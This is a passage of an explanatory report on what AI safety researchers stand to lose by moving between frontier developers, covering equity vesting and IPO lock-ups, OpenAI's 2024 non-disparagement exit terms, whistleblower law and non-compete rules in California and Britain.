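Holders of OpenAI equity will probably rely on tender offers to sell it for some time yet. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but warned that the listing might "be a while" (Mint, *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*). Sam Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview with Fortune, citing the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). His finance chief had told staff in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027 (Financial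 Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*). The lock-up terms are unknown because the filing is still confidential. OpenAI must publish it at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors (SmartAsset, *OpenAI Stock IPO*).

The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. They should be able to sell the rest after the next quarterly results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first, so by mid-May 2027. The founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. The early releases also cover former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so a researcher who leaves during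 the lock-up still gets them.

Under an unusual rule, Anthropic's employees must also commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date for any sales after those early ones, and many must then wait 60 days before selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule protects them from accusations of insider trading but makes it harder to raise money quickly for a move. Someone who has already left may be free of the rule, but insider-trading law still applies to them.

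### A worked example

Suppose a safety researcher receives 4,000 units worth $1,000 each, or $4 million in total. The units vest evenly over 48 months. If she leaves after 18 months, when each unit is worth $3,000, she keeps 1,500 units worth $4.5 million and forfeits 2,500 worth $7.5 million on paper.

If she had stayed, those 2,500 units would have vested over the next 30 months, at $250,000 a month. A rival can match that with a $7.5 million grant that vests over 30 months. If it spreads the same $7.5 million over the usual 48 months, she receives about $156,000 a month and is $2.8 million behind after 30 months. To match the old monthly rate on a 48-month schedule, the rival has to offer $12 million.

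An ordinary offer of a $4 million grant, the same size as her original one, would pay about $83,000 a month, only a third of what she gave up. These figures exclude tax, further grants from either company and any change in share price after she moves.

The result depends heavily on when she leaves and what a unit is worth that day.

| Case | Keeps | Forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| Month 18, unit worth $3,000 | 1,500 units, $4.5 million | 2,500 units, $7.5 million |
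| Month 11, one-year cliff, unit worth $3,000 | Nothing | 4,000 units, $12 million |
| Month 11, no cliff, unit worth $3,000 | 917 units, $2.75 million | 3,083 units, $9.25 million |
| Month 18, unit worth $1,500 | 1,500 units, $2.25 million | 2,500 units, $3.75 million |
| Month 18, unit still worth $1,000 | 1,500 units, $1.5 million | 2,500 units, $2.5 million |

By month 18 she has passed her old employer's one-year cliff, but the rival may impose its own. If it does and dismisses her after 11 months, she gets none of the rival's equity, whereas staying in her old job would have earned her $2.75 million over the same period.

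A lock-up delays when she can sell her units but doesn't change how many she keeps. On terms like Anthropic's, she could sell 150 of her vested units ($450,000) on the first day of trading and another 525 ($1.6 million) after the annual results. She would have to hold the remaining 825 until the lock-up ended. If the price fell by half before then, she would lose more than $1.2 million on those units.

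She could be worse off at a company that hasn't listed. At month 18 she would not have held any units for two years, so she could have sold nothing under the rules of OpenAI's October 2025 tender. Anthropic's 2025 buyback would have excluded her too, because it required two years at the company, and it limited sales to 20% of a person's shares and $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. With $4.5 million on paper that she couldn't spend, she might reasonably prefer a smaller payment in cash to a larger grant of a rival's private shares. If she valued unsaleable equity at 20% below its paper price, $6 million in cash or freely tradable shares would replace the $7.5 million.

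If the old employer's share price falls, a rival can spend less to replace what she forfeits. At $1,500 a unit, the rival needs to replace only $3.75 million. Options would lose proportionally more of their value. If her 4,000 units were options with an exercise price of $1,000, she would forfeit $5 million at a share price of $3,000 and nothing of immediate value at $1,000.

Share prices could also fall after she moves. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed the next day at $88.65, a drop of about 20%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that other AI companies' shares also fell in early trading on the second day. Moving between developers therefore gives little protection against a general fall in AI shares, and a buy-out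 paid in the rival's stock could lose value as quickly as the equity it replaced.

### Why rising valuations make leaving costlier

A company normally sets the dollar value of a new recruit's grant when it makes the offer, but the unvested part of an old grant rises with the old employer's share price. When the unit in the example tripled in value, the cost of leaving rose from $2.5 million to $7.5 million, while an ordinary offer from a rival might not have risen at all.

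Valuations at the leading developers have risen much faster than that. OpenAI's rose from $157 billion in November 2024 to $1.25 trillion two years later. Anthropic's rose from less than $20 billion to $965 billion in about two years, before it listed. A share's price rises less than the company's valuation because companies issue new shares as they grow, but the increase has still been enormous.

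Rao's 14 million options, for example, covered shares worth $18.2 million at the exercise price of $1.30. If the options kept vesting on schedule, about 5 million were still unvested when Anthropic listed at $83 a share, and he would have forfeited roughly $400 million by leaving that day. Few safety researchers received nearly as many options, but someone with a hundredth of his grant would have forfeited about $4 million.

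The researchers with the most to lose by leaving probably joined one to three years before a sharp rise in the share price. Those who joined early may lose little because most of their equity has vested, while those who joined just before the listing received grants at a price that had already risen.

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four-fifths of its staff had been there less than 21 months. A four-year grant made when they joined would be less than half vested. Those who joined early in that period may therefore be among the least able to leave without a large loss.

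The average of about $9 million in unvested options per Anthropic employee, based on June 2026 figures, also leaves out RSUs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for RSUs, which adds more than $4 million per employee. This is an accounting figure and doesn't show how evenly the company spread the grants, but it suggests that estimates based on options alone are too low.

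Rising prices also make vested equity more valuable, and a researcher who can sell enough of it may stop worrying about the rest. The research firm Sacra estimated before the listing that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees held at least $1 million of vested equity before tax. Reuters could not verify the model behind the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, many people will be able to afford to leave once the lock-up ends, even though they would lose a lot of money by doing so.

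### Shares in a former employer as a conflict of interest

A researcher who keeps a large vested holding has a financial interest in her old employer's success, which matters if her new job involves judging that company's safety. Suppose the researcher in the example joins an independent evaluator and tests her old employer's next model. If a bad result delayed the model's release and cut the share price by 10%, her holding would lose $450,000 in value.

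A researcher who keeps equity in a developer after leaving might still judge its model fairly, or even too harshly in order to prove her independence, but outsiders would struggle to tell. They could reasonably give more weight to her criticism than to her praise, since criticism goes against her financial interest. Coxon, for example, kept his OpenAI stake when he moved to Anthropic and later criticised both companies.

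Safety staff who stay at a company have a larger financial conflict of interest than those who leave. The researcher had $12 million that depended on the company's share price before she left and $4.5 million afterwards. If a company relies on its own safety staff to approve launches, a rule that bars former employees with shares from evaluating it would exclude people with smaller stakes than the staff giving approval. Former employees also know where to look for problems, so excluding all of them would lose useful expertise.

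Shares kept from a former employer can partly offset a researcher's financial stake in a rival they join. Someone who owns stock in both OpenAI and Anthropic gains less when one beats the other, and may be more willing to share safety methods. But they still lose money if regulation slows the whole industry, so owning both doesn't make them neutral about AI policy.

Selling shares in a former employer is the cleanest way to remove the conflict of interest, but if the company is private, the researcher may have to wait for a tender offer. Until then, the new employer can require disclosure and keep the researcher out of decisions about the old company. US federal law generally bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. A researcher who joined a government testing body with OpenAI shares they couldn't sell might therefore need a waiver to work on OpenAI, the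 company they know best.

### What a mover can do about the loss

Waiting makes the most sense when a vesting date is close. In the example, each extra month is worth $250,000, and under quarterly vesting someone who leaves a week before a vesting date could lose $750,000. Since OpenAI's units vested until the last day of employment, a researcher could give notice before a vesting date and leave after it. But the company might end the job before that date, so it's safer to give notice once the units have vested.

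Waiting for a tender offer is harder to justify, because OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 sales and Anthropic's 2025 buyback included former employees. So did Anthropic's April 2026 tender, in which holders sold about $4.66 billion of shares, according to IBTimes UK. But the rules can change with each sale, and length of service may matter. If the researcher stayed from month 18 to month 24, she would vest another 500 units, worth $1.5 million, and might qualify for a sale that would otherwise exclude her. Someone who thinks the next six months are critical for AI safety should probably leave anyway.

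A buy-out grant lets the researcher move at once, at the new employer's expense. It suits a researcher the new employer badly wants, and it works best if it has no cliff and vests as fast as the old grant would have. Not every company will agree to one. Anthropic doesn't negotiate the levels that determine its employees' pay, and a rival may be unwilling to spend $7.5 million on one safety researcher. Like any multi-year package, a buy-out also ties the researcher to the new company.

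The terms on dismissal deserve as much attention as the size of the grant. Rao's contract gives him extra vesting if Anthropic dismisses him without cause or he leaves for "good reason", Financial Express reports. A senior safety recruit could ask for similar protection, with "good reason" defined to include losing the role or team they came to lead. This is a realistic risk, since Dylan Scandinaro's job at OpenAI changed after about five months. Ordinary researchers have less bargaining power, but they could still ask the new company to waive any vesting cliff if it dismisses them in the first year.

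Pledging equity to charity helps with the conflict of interest more than with the cost of leaving. Researchers who leave forfeit their unvested shares whether or not they have pledged them, so a pledge only changes who bears the loss. A pledge may make the loss easier to accept for a researcher who never planned to spend the money, but it could also make leaving harder, because a charity the researcher cares about would receive less.

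Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges, so they legally keep their financial interest. A researcher who irrevocably gives vested shares to a charity no longer profits personally when the price rises, but may still want it to rise for the charity's sake. Selling the shares and donating the cash avoids this problem, but until a company goes public, its staff may need its permission to sell or donate shares.

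## Non-disparagement and confidentiality terms in exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they would lose their vested equity unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also banned them from revealing its terms, and the public learned of it only after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

Exit agreements can restrict speech through confidentiality terms, which cover information the employee learned at work, and non-disparagement clauses, which cover criticism, including criticism based entirely on public facts.

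### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In its 2024 termination letter, OpenAI told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. Companies often ask for one, usually in exchange for severance pay that the employee hasn't already earned, but OpenAI offered only the units that the employee had already earned.

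The attached agreement, called a General Release, went far beyond giving up claims:

- The employee could not make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements.
- The employee had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but were liable if any of these people told someone else.
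- The employee could not use or disclose proprietary information, which included trade secrets but also OpenAI's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies".
- The employee could not interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers or investors.
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees.
- Most disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco instead of a court.

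The agreement still allowed a leaver to file charges with a government agency, give information to an official investigation, obey a court order and use rights protected by labour law. It had no exception for warning the public about a safety problem, or for telling a new manager why the old job had become intolerable.

Vox reported that the founding documents of the company that held employees' equity also let OpenAI reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who could take part in tender offers. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, adds that OpenAI claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value", which it officially put at $0.

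OpenAI also pressured people to sign quickly. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the termination letter allowed 60. An OpenAI representative told someone who asked for two more weeks that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". Another departing employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he couldn't sell them in future tender offers. That was almost as bad for someone with no other way to sell. Most people signed. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI extended the deadline for those who insisted.

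The agreement may not have been enforceable. Under American contract law, each side generally has to give something of value, and letting people keep what they already own doesn't normally count. OpenAI could reply that its grant agreements had always required a release. That would be a reasonable defence of an ordinary release of claims, but a weak defence of a lifelong ban on criticism. According to comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post about who was still under the agreement, one signatory later received legal advice that the whole agreement probably wouldn't hold up. But few people would want to risk millions of dollars to test whether it would.

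### Altman's apology

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May, two days after Jan Leike resigned. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy.

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that he had not known about the provision, that it should never have been in the exit papers, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed".

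On 22 May Vox published documents that made this hard to believe. Altman had signed the equity company's founding documents on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the termination letter, and Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer, signed the release. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February, but Lightcap's signature appears on papers dated 29 April with the same wording.

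Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. But the clause was not routine. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Kwon's position is harder to defend than Altman's, because the termination letter is short and states the threat in one plain sentence. For employees, which executives knew mattered less than the fact that OpenAI's staff were applying the policy to everyone who left.

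### The release memo and who received it

Altman and other executives took questions at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). In a letter to former employees the next day, OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement, and said it would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms, NBC Los Angeles reports. Non-solicitation terms stop leavers from recruiting former colleagues or pursuing the company's customers. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

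OpenAI made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. The exception probably affects few people, but they may be important. Mowshowitz suggests that Dario Amodei could have a mutual agreement, which is plausible because his group negotiated over disparagement when it left to found Anthropic. If he does, it hasn't stopped him from saying publicly that he didn't trust OpenAI's leaders.

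The number of people OpenAI released from non-disparagement terms is unclear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) put it at "a majority" of past employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported being released. The post concluded that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone.

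Five out of 500 counts only public statements, though, and people had reasons to stay quiet after their release. One former employee noticed that OpenAI had freed him to criticise the company but not to reveal that the agreement had existed. He mentioned his release only after asking human resources for permission. Others may have had nothing to say. The number of people released is therefore probably much closer to Bloomberg's majority than to five.

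The emails also differed. OpenAI told some recipients that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, and sent others a release from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so Mowshowitz doubts that an email is binding. A court would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI punish someone for relying on its written promise, but a cautious person would still want a signed release.

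In May 2024, OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their shares at the same price "regardless of where they work", but it didn't promise to let its critics sell. Former employees took part in its 2025 and 2026 share sales, which suggests that OpenAI hasn't excluded them as a group, though this doesn't rule out that it excluded individual critics.

### How the terms affect a move

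A threat to vested equity makes leaving much more expensive. The researcher in the earlier example forfeited $7.5 million in unvested units. Under OpenAI's old terms, leaving without signing would also have put her $4.5 million in vested units at risk. A rival that wanted to protect her freedom to speak would have had to offer 60% more to cover both amounts.

If the researcher signed the agreement, she could keep her $4.5 million and take the new job, so it would hardly have delayed her. Even a dispute over the wording might take only weeks, and she could start work elsewhere while her lawyer handled it.

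The greater harm is lost information. Piper writes that after Leike announced his resignation without explanation, people speculated about whether OpenAI had forced staff out or was hiding a dangerous project. Leike soon explained why he had resigned, but most others who left never did. Colleagues deciding whether to follow them, and safety researchers at other companies considering a job at OpenAI, could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

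A new employer also needs to know why a recruit left. Suppose a researcher resigned because managers ignored her test results, and her exit agreement bars her from telling "any third party." A strict reading of that phrase would include the manager interviewing her. If she can't explain why she left, the new employer may suspect poor performance, and it can't learn from the old company's mistake.

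The clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships might also have discouraged group moves, since a departing employee could worry that inviting former colleagues to join her would breach it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause only stopped people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships.

Some former employees went on to evaluate or regulate AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists people at government AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, who might have signed non-disparagement agreements. It questions whether the public can trust an evaluator who is legally barred from criticising one of the companies concerned. A commenter replied that the agreements would make little difference, because people in such jobs already avoid criticising individual companies in public in order to seem impartial. That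 is fair for everyday work, but if an evaluator discovered something alarming, the public wouldn't know that the evaluator had a personal reason to keep quiet.

One person who signed a non-disparagement agreement and later worked at METR, the evaluator, wrote that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She thought the agreement had probably influenced her a little, because she wanted AI companies to trust her to keep her word and keep secrets. She thought confidentiality agreements discouraged criticism far more, as did the companies' informal power, such as their ability to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. This is one person's account, but it suggests that OpenAI's 2024 reforms removed one of the weaker obstacles to speaking freely.

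### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A former employee who described how to get past a model's safeguards could help someone misuse it. Companies also need to protect expensive research and the privacy of staff who complain about colleagues. If a company couldn't rely on its safety researchers to keep secrets, it would probably show them less, and they would do their jobs worse.

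The terms also look less unusual to people who write employment contracts. One told Mowshowitz that anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and that employees who sign without consulting a lawyer have themselves to blame. But this person also thought a seven-day deadline was unacceptable.

There is also little evidence that exit agreements stopped people from moving. Leike, for example, announced his job at Anthropic within two weeks of resigning. No safety researcher is publicly known to have turned down a job at a rival because of OpenAI's exit papers. The secrecy clause would have hidden some such cases, which weakens this evidence, but most people who had already decided to leave probably signed and left.

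These arguments justify keeping information confidential much better than they justify banning criticism. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law already protect a company's trade secrets, and the duties they impose outlast any exit agreement. A non-disparagement clause adds a ban on unfavourable opinions. A company might reasonably pay for such a promise when it settles a dispute with one employee, but requiring it from every safety researcher who wants to keep their own shares is much harder to justify.

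Confidentiality can still silence important criticism. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks, but they gave few details. Confidentiality may explain the lack of detail, which left readers unable to judge how serious the problems were.

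By October 2026, people leaving OpenAI could at least criticise it openly. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that the three safety researchers dismissed that month, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, posted a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI had dismissed them over sensitive information, but Balesni said the complaint in his exit call was that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. As long as they do, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company is invoking confidentiality to protect real secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

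### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic acknowledged in mid-2024 that it too had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Severance usually goes to people who are dismissed or laid off, so many departing employees would never have received one of these agreements. Anthropic said it had never tied the terms to vested equity, so someone who refused to sign stood to lose a severance payment but not the shares they had already earned.

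At least one former Anthropic employee had an agreement that, like OpenAI's, also forbade revealing the non-disparagement clause. Anthropic first described some of its old agreements as unclear on this point, but critics objected that the ones they knew of were explicit. The company said it had begun removing the terms on 1 June 2024, after the reports about OpenAI. It told everyone who had signed that they could say so, and promised not to enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

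Anthropic has since put a similar promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes how the company manages severe risks. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic won't impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from raising safety concerns in public. It may still offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause can't cover safety concerns or forbid people from revealing that it exists.

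This is the clearest public commitment by any frontier developer, but that passage doesn't define a safety concern, so someone who accused managers of lying about a launch date might not know whether the promise covered them. Anthropic can also revise the policy, as it did several times in 2026. A departing employee would be safer with the same wording in their own agreement.

Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that this channel doesn't cover every violation of law and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hadn't published.

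Much less is known about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One former OpenAI employee mentioned a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, and called it far more normal than OpenAI's terms. In a 2018 survey by TeamBlind, a workplace social network, more than 15% of tech workers said a non-disclosure agreement had silenced them, according to IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024). The survey is old and self-selected, so it shows only that the practice was common well beyond AI.

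### What the law allows companies to restrict

No single American law bans non-disparagement clauses. Several laws instead protect particular kinds of speech, mostly reports to the authorities.

| Law | What it protects | Main gap for safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal labour law | Employees' discussion of their working conditions | Excludes supervisors |
| Federal securities rules | Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Covers possible securities violations, not danger as such |
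| California's SB 53 | Certain reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the act | Doesn't cover statements to the press or a new employer |
| Other California employment law | Speech about discrimination, harassment or retaliation at work | Most safety disputes involve none of these |

The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that employers may not offer severance agreements whose broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms require workers to give up their labour rights. IT Brew notes that the decision doesn't apply to supervisors, so it would not help someone who led a safety team, as Leike did. For researchers who aren't supervisors, it is unclear whether a complaint about a model's danger counts as a complaint about working conditions. A later board could also reverse the ruling.

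An SEC rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission. The rule protects a safety researcher who believes a company has misled investors about a model's risks. This has become more relevant now that Anthropic sells shares to the public and describes its risks in official filings. The SEC also pays some whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and has fined companies that made staff give up these awards. In OpenAI's old release, departing employees waived money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf, which they could easily have read as covering such an award.

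SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, deals with AI risk most directly. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent a covered employee from reporting certain dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

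The law covers only employees with safety duties, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The text refers to employees and doesn't make clear whether it protects someone who reports a danger after leaving. It also gives no right to explain a resignation in public.

Fortune (2024) reports that in California, a non-disparagement clause can't stop an employee from speaking about discrimination, harassment or retaliation at work. Someone whose employer punished them for raising a safety problem could therefore talk about the punishment, and would probably have to reveal something about the problem in the process.

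Senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, and bar employers from making them waive that protection by contract. Until Congress enacts it, departing employees have to rely on the existing patchwork of laws.

These laws would not have solved the main problem with OpenAI's 2024 agreement, which was that it kept people from speaking to the public, their former colleagues and their next employer. The law still does little to protect those conversations, and the agreement already allowed people to take part in official investigations. OpenAI changed its terms because of press coverage and anger among its staff.

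### What to check before signing

The best time to ask about exit terms is before accepting a job, when the company most wants to please the recruit. Someone who is already leaving should go through the papers with an employment lawyer and check these points:

- **What refusing would cost.** It may be reasonable to sign in return for new money such as severance. If the company is offering only vested equity, the lawyer should compare the exit papers with the original grant and the equity plan.
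- **The right to sell.** The company should confirm in writing that a leaver can join future tender offers on the same terms as other former employees, and whether it can buy the shares back and at what price.
- **The deadline.** A leaver can ask for more time in writing and should not sign merely because the company says everyone does.
- **Limits on criticism.** If the company insists on a non-disparagement clause, the leaver can ask for an end date and for exceptions covering true statements and safety concerns.
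- **Secrecy about the agreement.** The leaver should be free to show the restrictions to a new employer, which needs to know what the recruit can't discuss or do.
- **Older promises.** The confidentiality agreement signed on the first day usually stays in force, even if the leaver signs nothing on the last. OpenAI's release expressly preserved it.
- **Reports to the authorities.** The papers should allow reports to any government agency without notice to the company, and should leave the right to a whistleblower award intact.
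- **Later changes.** If the company offers to drop a clause, both sides should sign the change, and it should cover any duty to keep the clause secret.

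## Notice periods and non-compete clauses

A researcher in San Francisco can resign from one frontier developer and start at a rival within days. Someone with the same job in London may have to wait a year, because English courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses and courts in California enforce almost none.

Garden leave takes place during the notice period. The researcher has resigned but remains an employee on full pay, does no work and may not start another job. A non-compete clause takes effect when the job ends, and in Britain the researcher usually receives no pay while it lasts. Press reports often confuse the two, but a contract can require garden leave and then a non-compete.

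### California's ban

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints, so even a short non-compete is void. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. A safety researcher who sold a start-up to a developer could therefore have a valid non-compete, unlike an ordinary employee.

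California strengthened the ban in January 2024. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful even to include a void non-compete in an employment contract, and employers had to tell current and recent staff that their old clauses had no force. Section 16600.5 lets employees sue over such clauses, wherever and whenever they signed them. Some employers in the state still write them into contracts, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026), and a researcher who doesn't know the law might turn down an offer because of one.

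Under Section 16600.5, a California court would probably refuse to enforce a London researcher's non-compete clause if the researcher took a job in San Francisco. The old employer could still sue in England, where the researcher may have a home and savings. The new employer might rather wait for the clause to expire than take on that dispute.

Most employees in California can also leave without notice. Two weeks is customary, but the law doesn't require it.

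### The failed national ban

Elsewhere in the United States, the rules vary by state. Courts in New York can enforce reasonable non-competes, and a 2025 Florida law allows them to last up to four years.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have banned almost all non-competes nationwide. The agency estimated that 30 million workers had one. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals, and in February 2026 it removed the rule from the federal code.

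The FTC's new chairman had opposed the rule from the start. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that the agency had no authority to issue it and should instead take individual employers to court. The day before the vote, the agency had acted against a pet cremation company over its non-competes. Such cases may help low-paid workers but are unlikely to reach a few well-paid AI researchers.

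The rule's failure made little difference to researchers in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. It matters more to researchers at those companies' offices in other states.

### English law and Google DeepMind

An English court will enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Such interests include confidential information, customer relationships and sometimes the stability of key staff, as the law firm Goodwin Procter explains in *UK Non-Competes* (2026). The court looks at the employee's role, the length of the restriction and whether a narrower one would be enough. It may also consider time already spent on garden leave. The law sets no maximum length and doesn't require the employer to pay the employee during the restriction.

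A developer would probably argue that a safety researcher can't forget what she knows about its unreleased models. She could reply that much safety research is public and that her new job wouldn't help a rival compete. That reply would be more convincing from a theorist than from someone who had just tested the developer's next model.

Finding out whether a clause is reasonable can be expensive. Damien Couture, a trader in London, had already served 12 months' notice when his old firm, Jump Trading, tried to enforce a non-compete of up to another year. He spent almost £1 million on lawyers before they settled, The Irish Times reports. Few safety researchers could afford that risk unless the new employer paid. Couture still thinks non-competes of up to a year are fair, because after that people remember general skills rather than precise secrets.

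Google DeepMind's noncompete restrictions attracted attention in March 2025, when Nando de Freitas, a former director there who had since joined Microsoft, a competitor for the same researchers, posted about them. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* described restrictions lasting months for staff on projects such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, and a full year of paid leave for some senior researchers. Paid leave doesn't make researchers easier to hire, because a new employer still has to wait for them. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked, calling that "forever in AI". Nolan reported in June 2025 that the restrictions lasted six to twelve months and that researchers kept their normal salaries.

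Google told Business Insider that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. The accounts came largely from former employees, and none shows how many people had these terms. Edward Hughes, who left DeepMind to co-found the AI start-up Inherent, had only three months of garden leave, so the longer restrictions evidently didn't apply to everyone. But John Jumper's expected wait to join Anthropic suggests that DeepMind was still using long restrictions in 2026.

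These restrictions delay moves but don't prevent them, since Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in the Zeki data. However, some of those people worked in California, where a non-compete wouldn't have been enforceable.

### Reform in Britain

British governments have reviewed non-competes repeatedly since 2016 without changing the law, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). In 2023 the Conservative government promised to limit them to three months, but lost power before legislating. Some employers responded to the promise by lengthening notice periods.

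The Labour government asked for views on several options in November 2025, including a complete ban. In September 2026 more than 20 start-up founders urged it to act, in a letter that Hughes's company coordinated. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on 9 October, and the Budget on 28 October confirmed that it would cover the whole economy. But A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the government hadn't decided between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold, or said whether the law would apply to existing contracts. The government plans to give details in early 2027.

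Some of these options would do little for safety researchers. Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025) describes a possible ban on non-competes for people who earn less than £125,140, which would probably exclude most researchers at frontier developers. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), supports a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. A three-month limit would help researchers much more, provided it also covered garden leave. Otherwise, a developer could replace a long non-compete with a long notice period spent on garden leave.

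The Employment Lawyers Association expects employers to do that, according to City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour’s non-compete shake-up*. Another lawyer quoted there predicts that companies will share less confidential information with staff who seem likely to leave. That would be a serious drawback for safety researchers, who need access to models to test them.

Non-competes also slow the spread of methods for making models more powerful, which people worried about a race between developers may welcome. A developer could keep most of this benefit and still promise to waive the clause for anyone moving to a safety job at a rival, but it would have to trust the rival not to use the recruit's other knowledge. No frontier developer is known to have promised such a waiver.

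### Two researchers, one start date

Suppose two researchers, one in San Francisco and one in London, give notice on the same day to take safety jobs at the same rival. The London researcher's contract requires six months' notice, followed by a six-month non-compete.

| Time since giving notice | San Francisco | London |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | May lose access to the old employer's systems | May lose access and go on garden leave with full pay |
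| Week 2 | Finishes the customary notice and starts at the rival | Still works for the old employer on paper |
| Month 6 | Has spent more than five months at the rival | Garden leave ends and the non-compete begins, often without pay |
| Month 12 | Has spent more than eleven months at the rival | Starts at the rival |

The San Francisco researcher could start even sooner if her old employer didn't want her to work out her notice. She would still have to keep its information confidential, which can act like a non-compete if it keeps her from doing the work the rival hired her for.

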